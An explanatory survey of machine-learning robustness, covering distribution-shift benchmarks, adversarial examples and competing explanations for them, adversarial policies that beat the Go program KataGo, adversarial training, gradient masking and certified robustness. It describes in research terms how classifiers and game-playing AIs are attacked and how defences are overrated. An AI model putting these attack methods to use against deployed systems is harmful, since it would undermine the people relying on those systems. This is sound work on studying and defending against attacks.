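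*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of damage to images, such as snow, fog, blur and camera noise, at five strengths each. It compared each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early and much weaker network. ResNet-50's error rate on damaged images averaged 77% of AlexNet's, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images, 24% against 44%. The rise in ResNet-50's error rate from clean to damaged images averaged 105% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 did better on damaged images because it was a better classifier overall, even though damage increased its error rate slightly more. Some larger networks improved on both measures.

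Artificial damage is convenient to study, but models that withstand it don't always withstand the changes that occur in practice. Koh and colleagues therefore assembled WILDS, ten datasets with shifts from real applications. The table shows five of them, with scores in per cent.

| Task | What differs | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
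| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites, worst region | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Average against worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing computer code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Choosing the comparison score takes care, because the new conditions may be harder in themselves. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is hard to count even for a model trained there. For the wheat and satellite datasets, Koh and colleagues kept the test images the same and added some data from the new conditions to the training set. The gap in those rows therefore measures how much lower the score is when the training set lacks such data.

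Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because the shifts caused large drops in performance. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition from cars in new locations and judging the tone of product reviews from later years. WILDS is good evidence that natural shifts can harm performance, but it doesn't show how often they do. Poor results for a group don't always come from a shift. On New York police records, models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups didn't help. The researchers suspect that biased policing had made the data for those groups noisier.

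Three training methods designed to handle differences between groups or places mostly did no better than ordinary training on WILDS. The main exception was in detecting toxic comments, where group DRO, which did well on Waterbirds, raised accuracy in the worst group from 56% to 70%.

### Accuracy on the line

Every model lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this pattern held, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from simple statistical methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy under a shift, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on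 the satellite images. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, only moved it along the line.

This makes improvements harder to interpret, because a new model may do better under shift only by being more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) proposes a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's height above the line:

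effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β gives the accuracy under shift that the line predicts for a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. For the rebuilt ImageNet, Recht and colleagues' version of the line was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

in percentage points. It predicts 68.6% on the new images for a model that scored 80% on the old ones. A model that reached 72% would have an effective robustness of 3.4 points.

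A model can also rise above the line while its accuracy falls on both test sets. Suppose a change in training lowers ordinary accuracy from 80% to 70%, and accuracy on the new images from 68.6% to 60%. The line predicts 57.5% on the new images, so effective robustness is 2.5 points. The same paper therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under shift that a training method causes. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness. Few of the 204 models in the study did, and none improved both by much.

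The line also has exceptions. On the tissue slides, models that were all about 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. The pattern was also weaker for some kinds of artificial noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift, when training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant features.

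Underspecification is compatible with the line because Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues held it almost constant. A line can fit well over a wide range and still be little help in choosing between two models with nearly equal scores, as developers often must.

### Quality and stability

A study of self-driving cars shows why it matters whether people measure how well a model performs under shift or how much performance it loses. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where road users will go next. They divided about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's public data in three ways, each time holding back unusual scenes for testing. These had many irrelevant road users nearby, a high risk of conflict with other traffic, or unfamiliar road layouts.

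They scored the models on quality and stability. Quality compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that uses only the car's own past movement, without a map or other traffic. A score of 2 means the model's error is roughly half the naive predictor's. Stability compares a model's errors under a shift with its errors when the scenes are divided at random, so a score below 1 means it did worse under the shift. Both scores combine results on familiar and held-back scenes, and the table averages them over the three shifts. The last two columns show how far the best of six predictions was from the car's actual final position, for familiar and unfamiliar road layouts.

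| Model | Quality | Stability | Error on familiar layouts | Error on unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.7 m | 2.9 m |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.2 m | 3.5 m |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 3.9 m | 4.6 m |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 | 8.0 m | 7.7 m |

The naive predictor was the least accurate but the most stable. It never used the map, so an unfamiliar layout didn't remove any information it relied on, and its error even fell slightly. AutoBot's error rose by more than a third because what it had learned about roads no longer fully applied, but it was still less than half the naive predictor's error. The naive predictor looked stable because its performance was already poor, like that of a classifier that is right only half the time in both sunshine and snow.

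Stability is still worth measuring, since a large drop in performance is a sign that a model's test score is a poor guide to how it performs elsewhere. But stability can also depend on how difficult the scenes are. The unfamiliar layouts were mostly straight roads, which may be why the naive predictor did better on them.

How robust a model appears also depends on which error is measured. In the scenes with a high risk of conflict, errors in the final position rose by about 11% on average, but predicted paths came too close to another road user about 26% more often. AutoBot had the worst stability overall but the lowest rate of these near-collisions under all three shifts. The study covers one dataset, and the researchers trained each model only once per division, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

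### Does more data solve the problem?

One objection is that these failures come from narrow training sets and will become rare as training sets broaden. A model trained on data from every region, camera and type of weather would rarely receive unfamiliar inputs.

WILDS supports part of this. When Koh and colleagues added data from the new conditions, accuracy on wheat rose from 50% to 63%, and accuracy in the worst region of the satellite images rose from 32% to 49%, so some of the models' earlier errors came from a lack of examples. Broader data also seems to help with conditions nobody prepared for. BiT, trained on far more data than ResNet-50, was nearly three times as accurate on pixelated images and twice as accurate on ObjectNet. BiT was also a larger network, however, so the improvement can't all be credited to the data.

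BiT still lost more than 30 points on both tests, and chance differences in training still affected its results. Miller and colleagues found that training first on ImageNet left models on the same line for satellite images, so they gained no effective robustness, but put them on a different line for photographs from wildlife cameras. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger dataset alone rarely removes shortcuts, because it usually contains the same biases. For example, a few thousand photographs of cows on beaches might do more to stop a network from relying on grass to recognize cows than a million more photographs of cows on grass.

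Recent evidence on very broadly trained models is less precise. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) reviews vision foundation models, which learn general visual features from very large image collections and are then used for many different tasks. Gupta and Passerone altered driving scenes and other images to imitate shifts and noise, and the predictions of four widely used networks changed substantially. One of these networks had been trained on the much larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 categories. These examples illustrate such failures but don't show how often they occur.

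Language models are trained on much of the public internet, so it is hard to know whether a test is new to them. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) address this in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* by using competition mathematics problems, half of them never published online. They turn each problem into a template so they can change details, such as the lengths of a triangle's sides, and calculate the new answer. Some of these variants consistently misled models including GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. Broad training had evidently not made those models reliable, even on close variants of problems they could solve.

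More data helps most when it covers the conditions a system will meet, which developers have to know or guess. It helps least with a concept shift. If a hospital changes its definition of a disease, a model trained on records from before the change will learn the old definition, however many records there are. Someone has to notice that the old labels are out of date and provide new ones.

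## Why can a small deliberate change make a good model fail?

Fog or a new hospital scanner changes a model's inputs in ways that don't depend on how the model works. An attacker can instead search for the change that does the most damage, and for an ordinary image classifier that change is often too small for a person to notice.

### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in the pixels that would produce a different label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The altered images, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in a set "ostrich".

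Random changes did far less harm than deliberate ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The changes also fooled other networks some of the time. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit images. Changes designed for the first network made the second wrong in only 5.9% of cases, but enlarging the changes raised this to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a model without access to it by working on a similar one.

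"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests that adversarial examples are extremely rare but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. If so, ordinary test sets would almost never contain one.

### How small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. Consider a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

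score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a linear classifier adds up 1,000 weighted inputs and labels a sign "stop" if the total score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a particular stop sign scores +2. An attacker who can move each input by 0.05 does the most harm by lowering every input that has a positive weight and raising every input that has a negative one. Each move lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 5, from +2 to −3, so the classifier no longer labels the sign "stop".

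Now suppose noise randomly moves each input up or down by 0.05. About half of these moves raise the score and the rest lower it, so they mostly cancel out.

deliberate shift = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5

typical random shift = √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16

The chance that random moves of this size would take the score from +2 to below zero is less than one in 10³⁴. A developer could test the classifier with such noise for years without seeing a failure, even though an attacker could cause one on the first attempt. The deliberate change shifts the score √n times as far as a typical random one, where n is the number of inputs. That is about 32 times as far for 1,000 inputs, and about 388 times as far for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers.

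Resistance to noise is therefore a poor guide to resistance to an opponent, and Goodfellow and colleagues found the same in real networks. An ordinary network that read handwritten digits mislabelled 89% of adversarial examples. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack still mislabelled 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise.

Neural networks are not linear overall, but designers build them largely from parts that behave linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues produced their adversarial examples with a single calculation that treated the network as linear. The calculation's success was their main evidence that this linearity makes networks vulnerable. The ordinary network's average confidence was nearly 98% on the adversarial examples it got wrong. They also tried a different kind of model, which responds strongly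 only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It was wrong on 55% of adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those errors was about 1%. However, such models don't generalise well.

Later measurements count against the strict version of this explanation. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually lie on different pieces, and that a network is less linear in the harmful direction than in a random one. Excess linearity therefore can't be the whole cause, though the arithmetic above remains a useful guide because small effects can still add up in a network that isn't fully linear.

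### Geometry and shortage of data

Another explanation is that in spaces with many dimensions, even a tiny region of errors can be close to almost every input. Suppose each input is 1,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a model is wrong on one input in 100 million. However the errors are arranged, at least half of all inputs lie within about 5.6 units of an error, while two random inputs are typically about 45 units apart. With 150,528 numbers per input, two random inputs are typically about 550 units apart, but at least half of all inputs are still within about 5.6 units of an error.

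*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a proof of this kind for one artificial dataset. Networks trained on it were about as robust as their error rates allowed, and an attacker could reliably find errors even when fewer than one input in 100 million was misclassified. If the same were true of photographs, networks could become more robust only by making far fewer ordinary errors, but nobody had shown that it is. People also misclassify some photographs, yet the tiny changes that fool networks rarely fool them, so a non-zero error rate alone doesn't seem to explain why networks are vulnerable to such changes.

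A third suspicion was that networks have too little data and pick up accidental patterns in their training images. The experiment with two halves of the digit data is evidence against this, because an accidental pattern in one half shouldn't affect a network trained on the other. It is harder to dismiss a subtler version, that a network may have enough data to score well on a test but too little to withstand an attack. Theorists showed in 2018, for simple artificial data, that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

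### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature f as any number that can be calculated from an input x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

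E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture scores +0.3 on average for stop signs and −0.3 for other signs. An attacker who can shift the score by 0.5 in either direction can lower the stop-sign average to −0.2 and raise the other to +0.2, so the texture now indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training still encourages the model to use the texture, because it predicts the label in unaltered images.

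To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every photograph in a training set so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen new label. A picture of a dog might now get the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a fresh network on the altered photographs with their new labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on part of ImageNet.

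| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, new label picked at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, same new label for a whole class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible content in those images was misleading. If every dog in the training data is labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise dogs by their ears will label real dogs "cat" and fail the test. The fresh networks could do well only by learning from the faint changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

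This also explains why adversarial examples carry over between models, since different networks trained on similar data learn some of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tried five network designs and found that those that learned best from the altered photographs were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network. Fragile features resemble shortcuts such as recognising cows by grass, but they keep working on new photographs until someone alters them.

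The experiment is strong evidence that fragile but useful features exist and that networks use them. It doesn't show that all adversarial examples depend on them, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some that don't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these features are. If they were as good as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn general-purpose representations of images from them alone, and the paper argues that it can't.

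### What research since 2025 adds

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the relabelling experiment from everyday photographs to five collections of medical images, each from a different imaging method, and again finds that fragile features are enough for better-than-chance accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights. If both kinds exist, the older explanations may each be right about some cases.

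Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and let their effects accumulate on a single target. The effects add up as they do in the linear example, but across features within the network as well as pixels.

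Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the overlap that arises when a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used small artificial networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. When they made each feature rarer, the networks packed in more features and generally became more vulnerable. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. The amount of overlap wasn't the only factor, since vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether increasing robustness reduced superposition, not whether reducing superposition increased robustness, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

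*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also finds that superposition is enough to create vulnerability in artificial settings, and presents this as a complement to the older explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to connect superposition with fragile features, using artificial data in which a few features are strong and many more are weak and easily disrupted.

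A newer version of the geometric explanation is based on how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and generated many images that a network labelled "cat" with over 90% confidence. They estimated that, for small images made of 3,072 numbers, these "cat" images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while natural photographs of one class vary in only about 20. A region with about 3,060 dimensions nearly fills the space, so a picture of a dog or an aeroplane is never far from an image the network confidently labels "cat".

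Among 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust had regions far larger than the human equivalent. This correlation doesn't establish whether shrinking the regions would make a network robust. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, had equally large regions for sensible descriptions and for a string of random letters.

Gorton and Lewis state that no explanation is widely accepted. The relabelling experiment still seems the strongest piece of evidence, because it changed real training data and confirmed a surprising prediction. The explanations can all be true at once. Photographs contain many faint predictive signals, ordinary training encourages networks to use them, and a large number of inputs lets an attacker combine small effects.

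### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Go is a good test of whether these weaknesses disappear in a system that is far better than people at its task. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player removes a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. Programs have played Go better than any human for years, and they learn by playing against themselves.

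Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo using only legal moves. During training, the adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's parameters.

Their first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, and a simple hand-written rule stopped it completely. Their second found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50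 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and all of it went into exploiting one opponent. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

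KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then hardly ever won, but after further training it won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board more directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

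| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on example positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on example positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
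| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Against the version from December 2023, Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that won 91% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. The defences made successful attacks require more compute, and the separately trained adversary won almost no games when the program searched further ahead. Defending against any one fixed adversary was easy. But the programs learned to counter only the variants they had encountered, not the general attack, which a person can explain to a beginner. There appears to be no later published result in which a Go program withstands newly trained adversaries.

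KataGo can be so strong and still have such a serious weakness because the two concern different positions. It learned by playing itself, so its training favoured positions that arise between two strong players with the same habits, and on average it plays those very well. If large rings seldom decide such games, misjudging them hardly hurts its results in training. The adversary steers every game towards the positions that KataGo misjudges, however rarely they normally arise. Further gains in average strength need not fix the fault, because the games used to measure strength rarely expose it.

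Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the most likely cause, because changing the network did not remove the weakness. If so, the result may apply less directly to systems that learn in other ways, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. But Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because it has clear rules and few possible moves, and the programs trained against an opponent from the start. Language models also fail under deliberate attack, as jailbreaks show, but this does not establish whether more capable models resist better.

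### Do imperceptible changes matter?

The Go adversaries didn't hide their moves, whereas most research on adversarial examples has studied changes that people can't see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to keep their changes imperceptible, and couldn't find a compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture to avoid automatic detection, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Later tests support this finding, since most published sign attacks had no effect on commercial cars.

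Defending against tiny changes can also leave a model vulnerable to larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence at the time for handwritten digits and altered only the background, leaving the digit readable to any person. The defended network got none of the altered images right. Drawing a random straight line across the image also caused an error, typically within six attempts. They add that an attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it, since any model with a non-zero error rate already gets some ordinary inputs wrong. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier.

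Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with parts of this and replied in the paper itself. He and his colleagues had intended small changes as an easy-to-measure toy problem. If a change is tiny, the correct label stays the same, so a computer can score a model on any number of altered images without asking people to label them. With larger changes, someone has to judge whether the altered image still shows a stop sign. Goodfellow also argued that the share of possible inputs that a model gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against several models.

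Even the toy problem of resisting tiny changes is hard to measure. Finding the worst possible change is computationally intractable in general, so researchers test models with the best attacks they have. Later attacks showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported, and the defences that held up mostly failed against other kinds of change. These results support Gilmer and colleagues' practical point that a good score against tiny changes is weak evidence that a product is secure.

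The reply is more convincing as a case for basic research. If a method can't keep an image classifier's label steady under changes that obviously don't matter, it is unlikely to control a model's behaviour over every possible text and image. Salvatore and colleagues make a similar argument, describing adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for AI alignment. The Go results suggest that the lessons can apply beyond image classifiers, since those defences also stopped known attacks but failed against new ones.

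How much weight a developer should give to attacks also depends on how often they happen. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, then

overall error = (1 − q) × ordinary error + q × error under attack

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a more robust model made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. This threshold assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If errors that attackers choose do more harm than ordinary ones, the more robust model is worth using even when attackers supply a smaller share of the inputs.

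## Can robustness be trained in or proved, and at what cost?

Developers can make an image classifier much harder to fool by training it on images altered to make it fail. For some inputs, they can also prove that no small change will alter its answer. Both methods cover only the changes that someone specified in advance, and both usually make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

### Training on the worst allowed change

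Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), minimised the worst risk over input changes instead, which counts the loss after the most damaging allowed change to each image:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here L is the loss, f_θ is the network, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to an image x. In the usual test on small photographs, colour values run from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each one by at most 8. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the developer tries to minimise the loss that the attacker tries to maximise.

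Nobody can solve either half exactly for a large network. Adversarial training therefore alternates between two approximations:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate how each colour value affects the loss, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises it, without going past the limit.
3. Repeat step 2, typically ten times.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
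5. Start again with the next batch.

The search has to start again for every batch because each adjustment changes the network's weak points. As a result, a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Step 4 works because, under mild conditions, the parameter change that best lowers the loss at the worst input also best lowers the worst-case loss. This reasoning fails if the search finds an input change much weaker than the worst one. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that training on the older single-step attack did not protect networks from attacks that take many steps.

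Developers can also choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. A larger weight on the penalty favours robustness over ordinary accuracy.

### Scores then and now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. An ordinary network that is right on 94.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs has a robust accuracy of zero. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) traces the rise in robust accuracy from 44% for Madry and colleagues' network to 71% in 2023. A network with 73.7% has led since 2024, and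 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026.

The table gives ordinary accuracy, then robust accuracy, as percentages. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The 2019 results and the ImageNet leader come from Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the leaderboard's documentation. The last column comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, and gives only ordinary accuracy.

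| Images | Largest change per colour value | Best listed network from 2019 | Leader | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 89.7 / 59.5 | 93.7 / 73.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 59.2 / 28.4 | 75.2 / 42.7 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.6 / 29.2 | 78.6 / 59.7 | 91.0 |

On unaltered images, the leading robust networks trail the best ordinary ones by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on ImageNet. Under attack they lose a further 19 to 33 points. Part of the gap on unaltered images arises because robust networks often use older designs, so Bunzel also compared them with ordinary networks of the same design where figures for these were available. The average gap was 8 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The figures for ordinary networks come from different papers and training methods, so small differences mean little.

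Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the CIFAR-10 leader, also estimated how far larger networks and more images could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results to a formula. For perfect synthetic images it reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Getting there with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The leader took a little over 10²¹.

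Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the leading network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy was about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Some attacked pictures of horses, for example, no longer looked like horses. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The panel was small and came from the research team itself, but its answers cast doubt on the usual assumption that a change of 8 per colour value never affects the correct label.

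The benefits of scale also depend on the disturbance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on visible changes such as noise, coloured masks and unusual artistic styles. Failure rates were about 3 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected set of images, and models trained on roughly 155 times as many images came close to it but did no better.

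### Why published defences are often overrated

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because the attack can miss a harmful change of the allowed size.

Most attacks use the gradient, the calculated effect of each colour value on the loss, to decide how to change an image. A defence can make the gradient uninformative, for example by adding randomness, while leaving the model vulnerable to harmful changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. A standard attack then fails, but an attacker who knows how the defence works may still succeed. A sound evaluation therefore has to be adaptive, using an attack designed for the particular defence.

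*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence that combined a network's internal results at several noisy image resolutions. The defence looked convincing partly because attacks on it produced patterns that resembled the intended wrong class, as if the network had learned features that people recognise. Attacks adapted to the defence cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The team also had to correct its own early results, because a software bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted.

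RobustBench tries to prevent such errors by excluding defences that use randomness, block gradients or run an optimisation each time they classify an image. It also accepts adaptive results from outsiders and looks for the lowest known robust accuracy for each network. These precautions are useful because even an eligible defence can make the standard attacks overestimate robustness. One team added an extra operation to several leading networks, with the following effect on robust accuracy in per cent.

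| Images | Original network | With the addition, standard attacks | With the addition, lowest known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.7 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet | 59.6 | 62.1 | 58.9 |

An apparent gain of about two points became a small loss on all three. Bunzel, who ranks networks by the standard attacks alone, still listed 75.3% as the best CIFAR-10 result in July 2026.

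Such overestimates keep recurring because researchers adjust a defence until it stops the attacks they have, then publish the version that scores best. Testing against a fixed set of attacks can't show whether a defence removes a weakness or only stops those attacks. But real attackers choose their method after the defence is in place, as the new Go adversaries did against each defended version of KataGo.

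### Proving that an answer will not change

A proof doesn't depend on which attacks anyone has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter popularised one practical method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins clearly enough, a small change to the original image can't alter the result of the vote. The safe distance, or radius, is

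R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. Suppose the noise is 0.5, and a noisy copy gets the label "stop" with probability 0.9 and "speed limit" with probability 0.1. Then

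R = (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. A change of length 0.3 moves it by 0.6 standard deviations, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Even if the network's errors lie in the worst places, the probability of "stop" can't fall below Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. For a change of length 0.64, this lower limit falls to 50%, and another label could win.

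In practice the system must estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to calculate a radius, and allowed a one in 1,000 chance that the certificate was wrong. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, a calculation like the 3/n rule shows that p_A is at least 99.993%. With noise of 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.9, the largest that 100,000 samples can support at that noise level. When the vote is too close, the system abstains. On ImageNet, one of their networks was provably correct on 49% of test images for any change shorter than 0.5.

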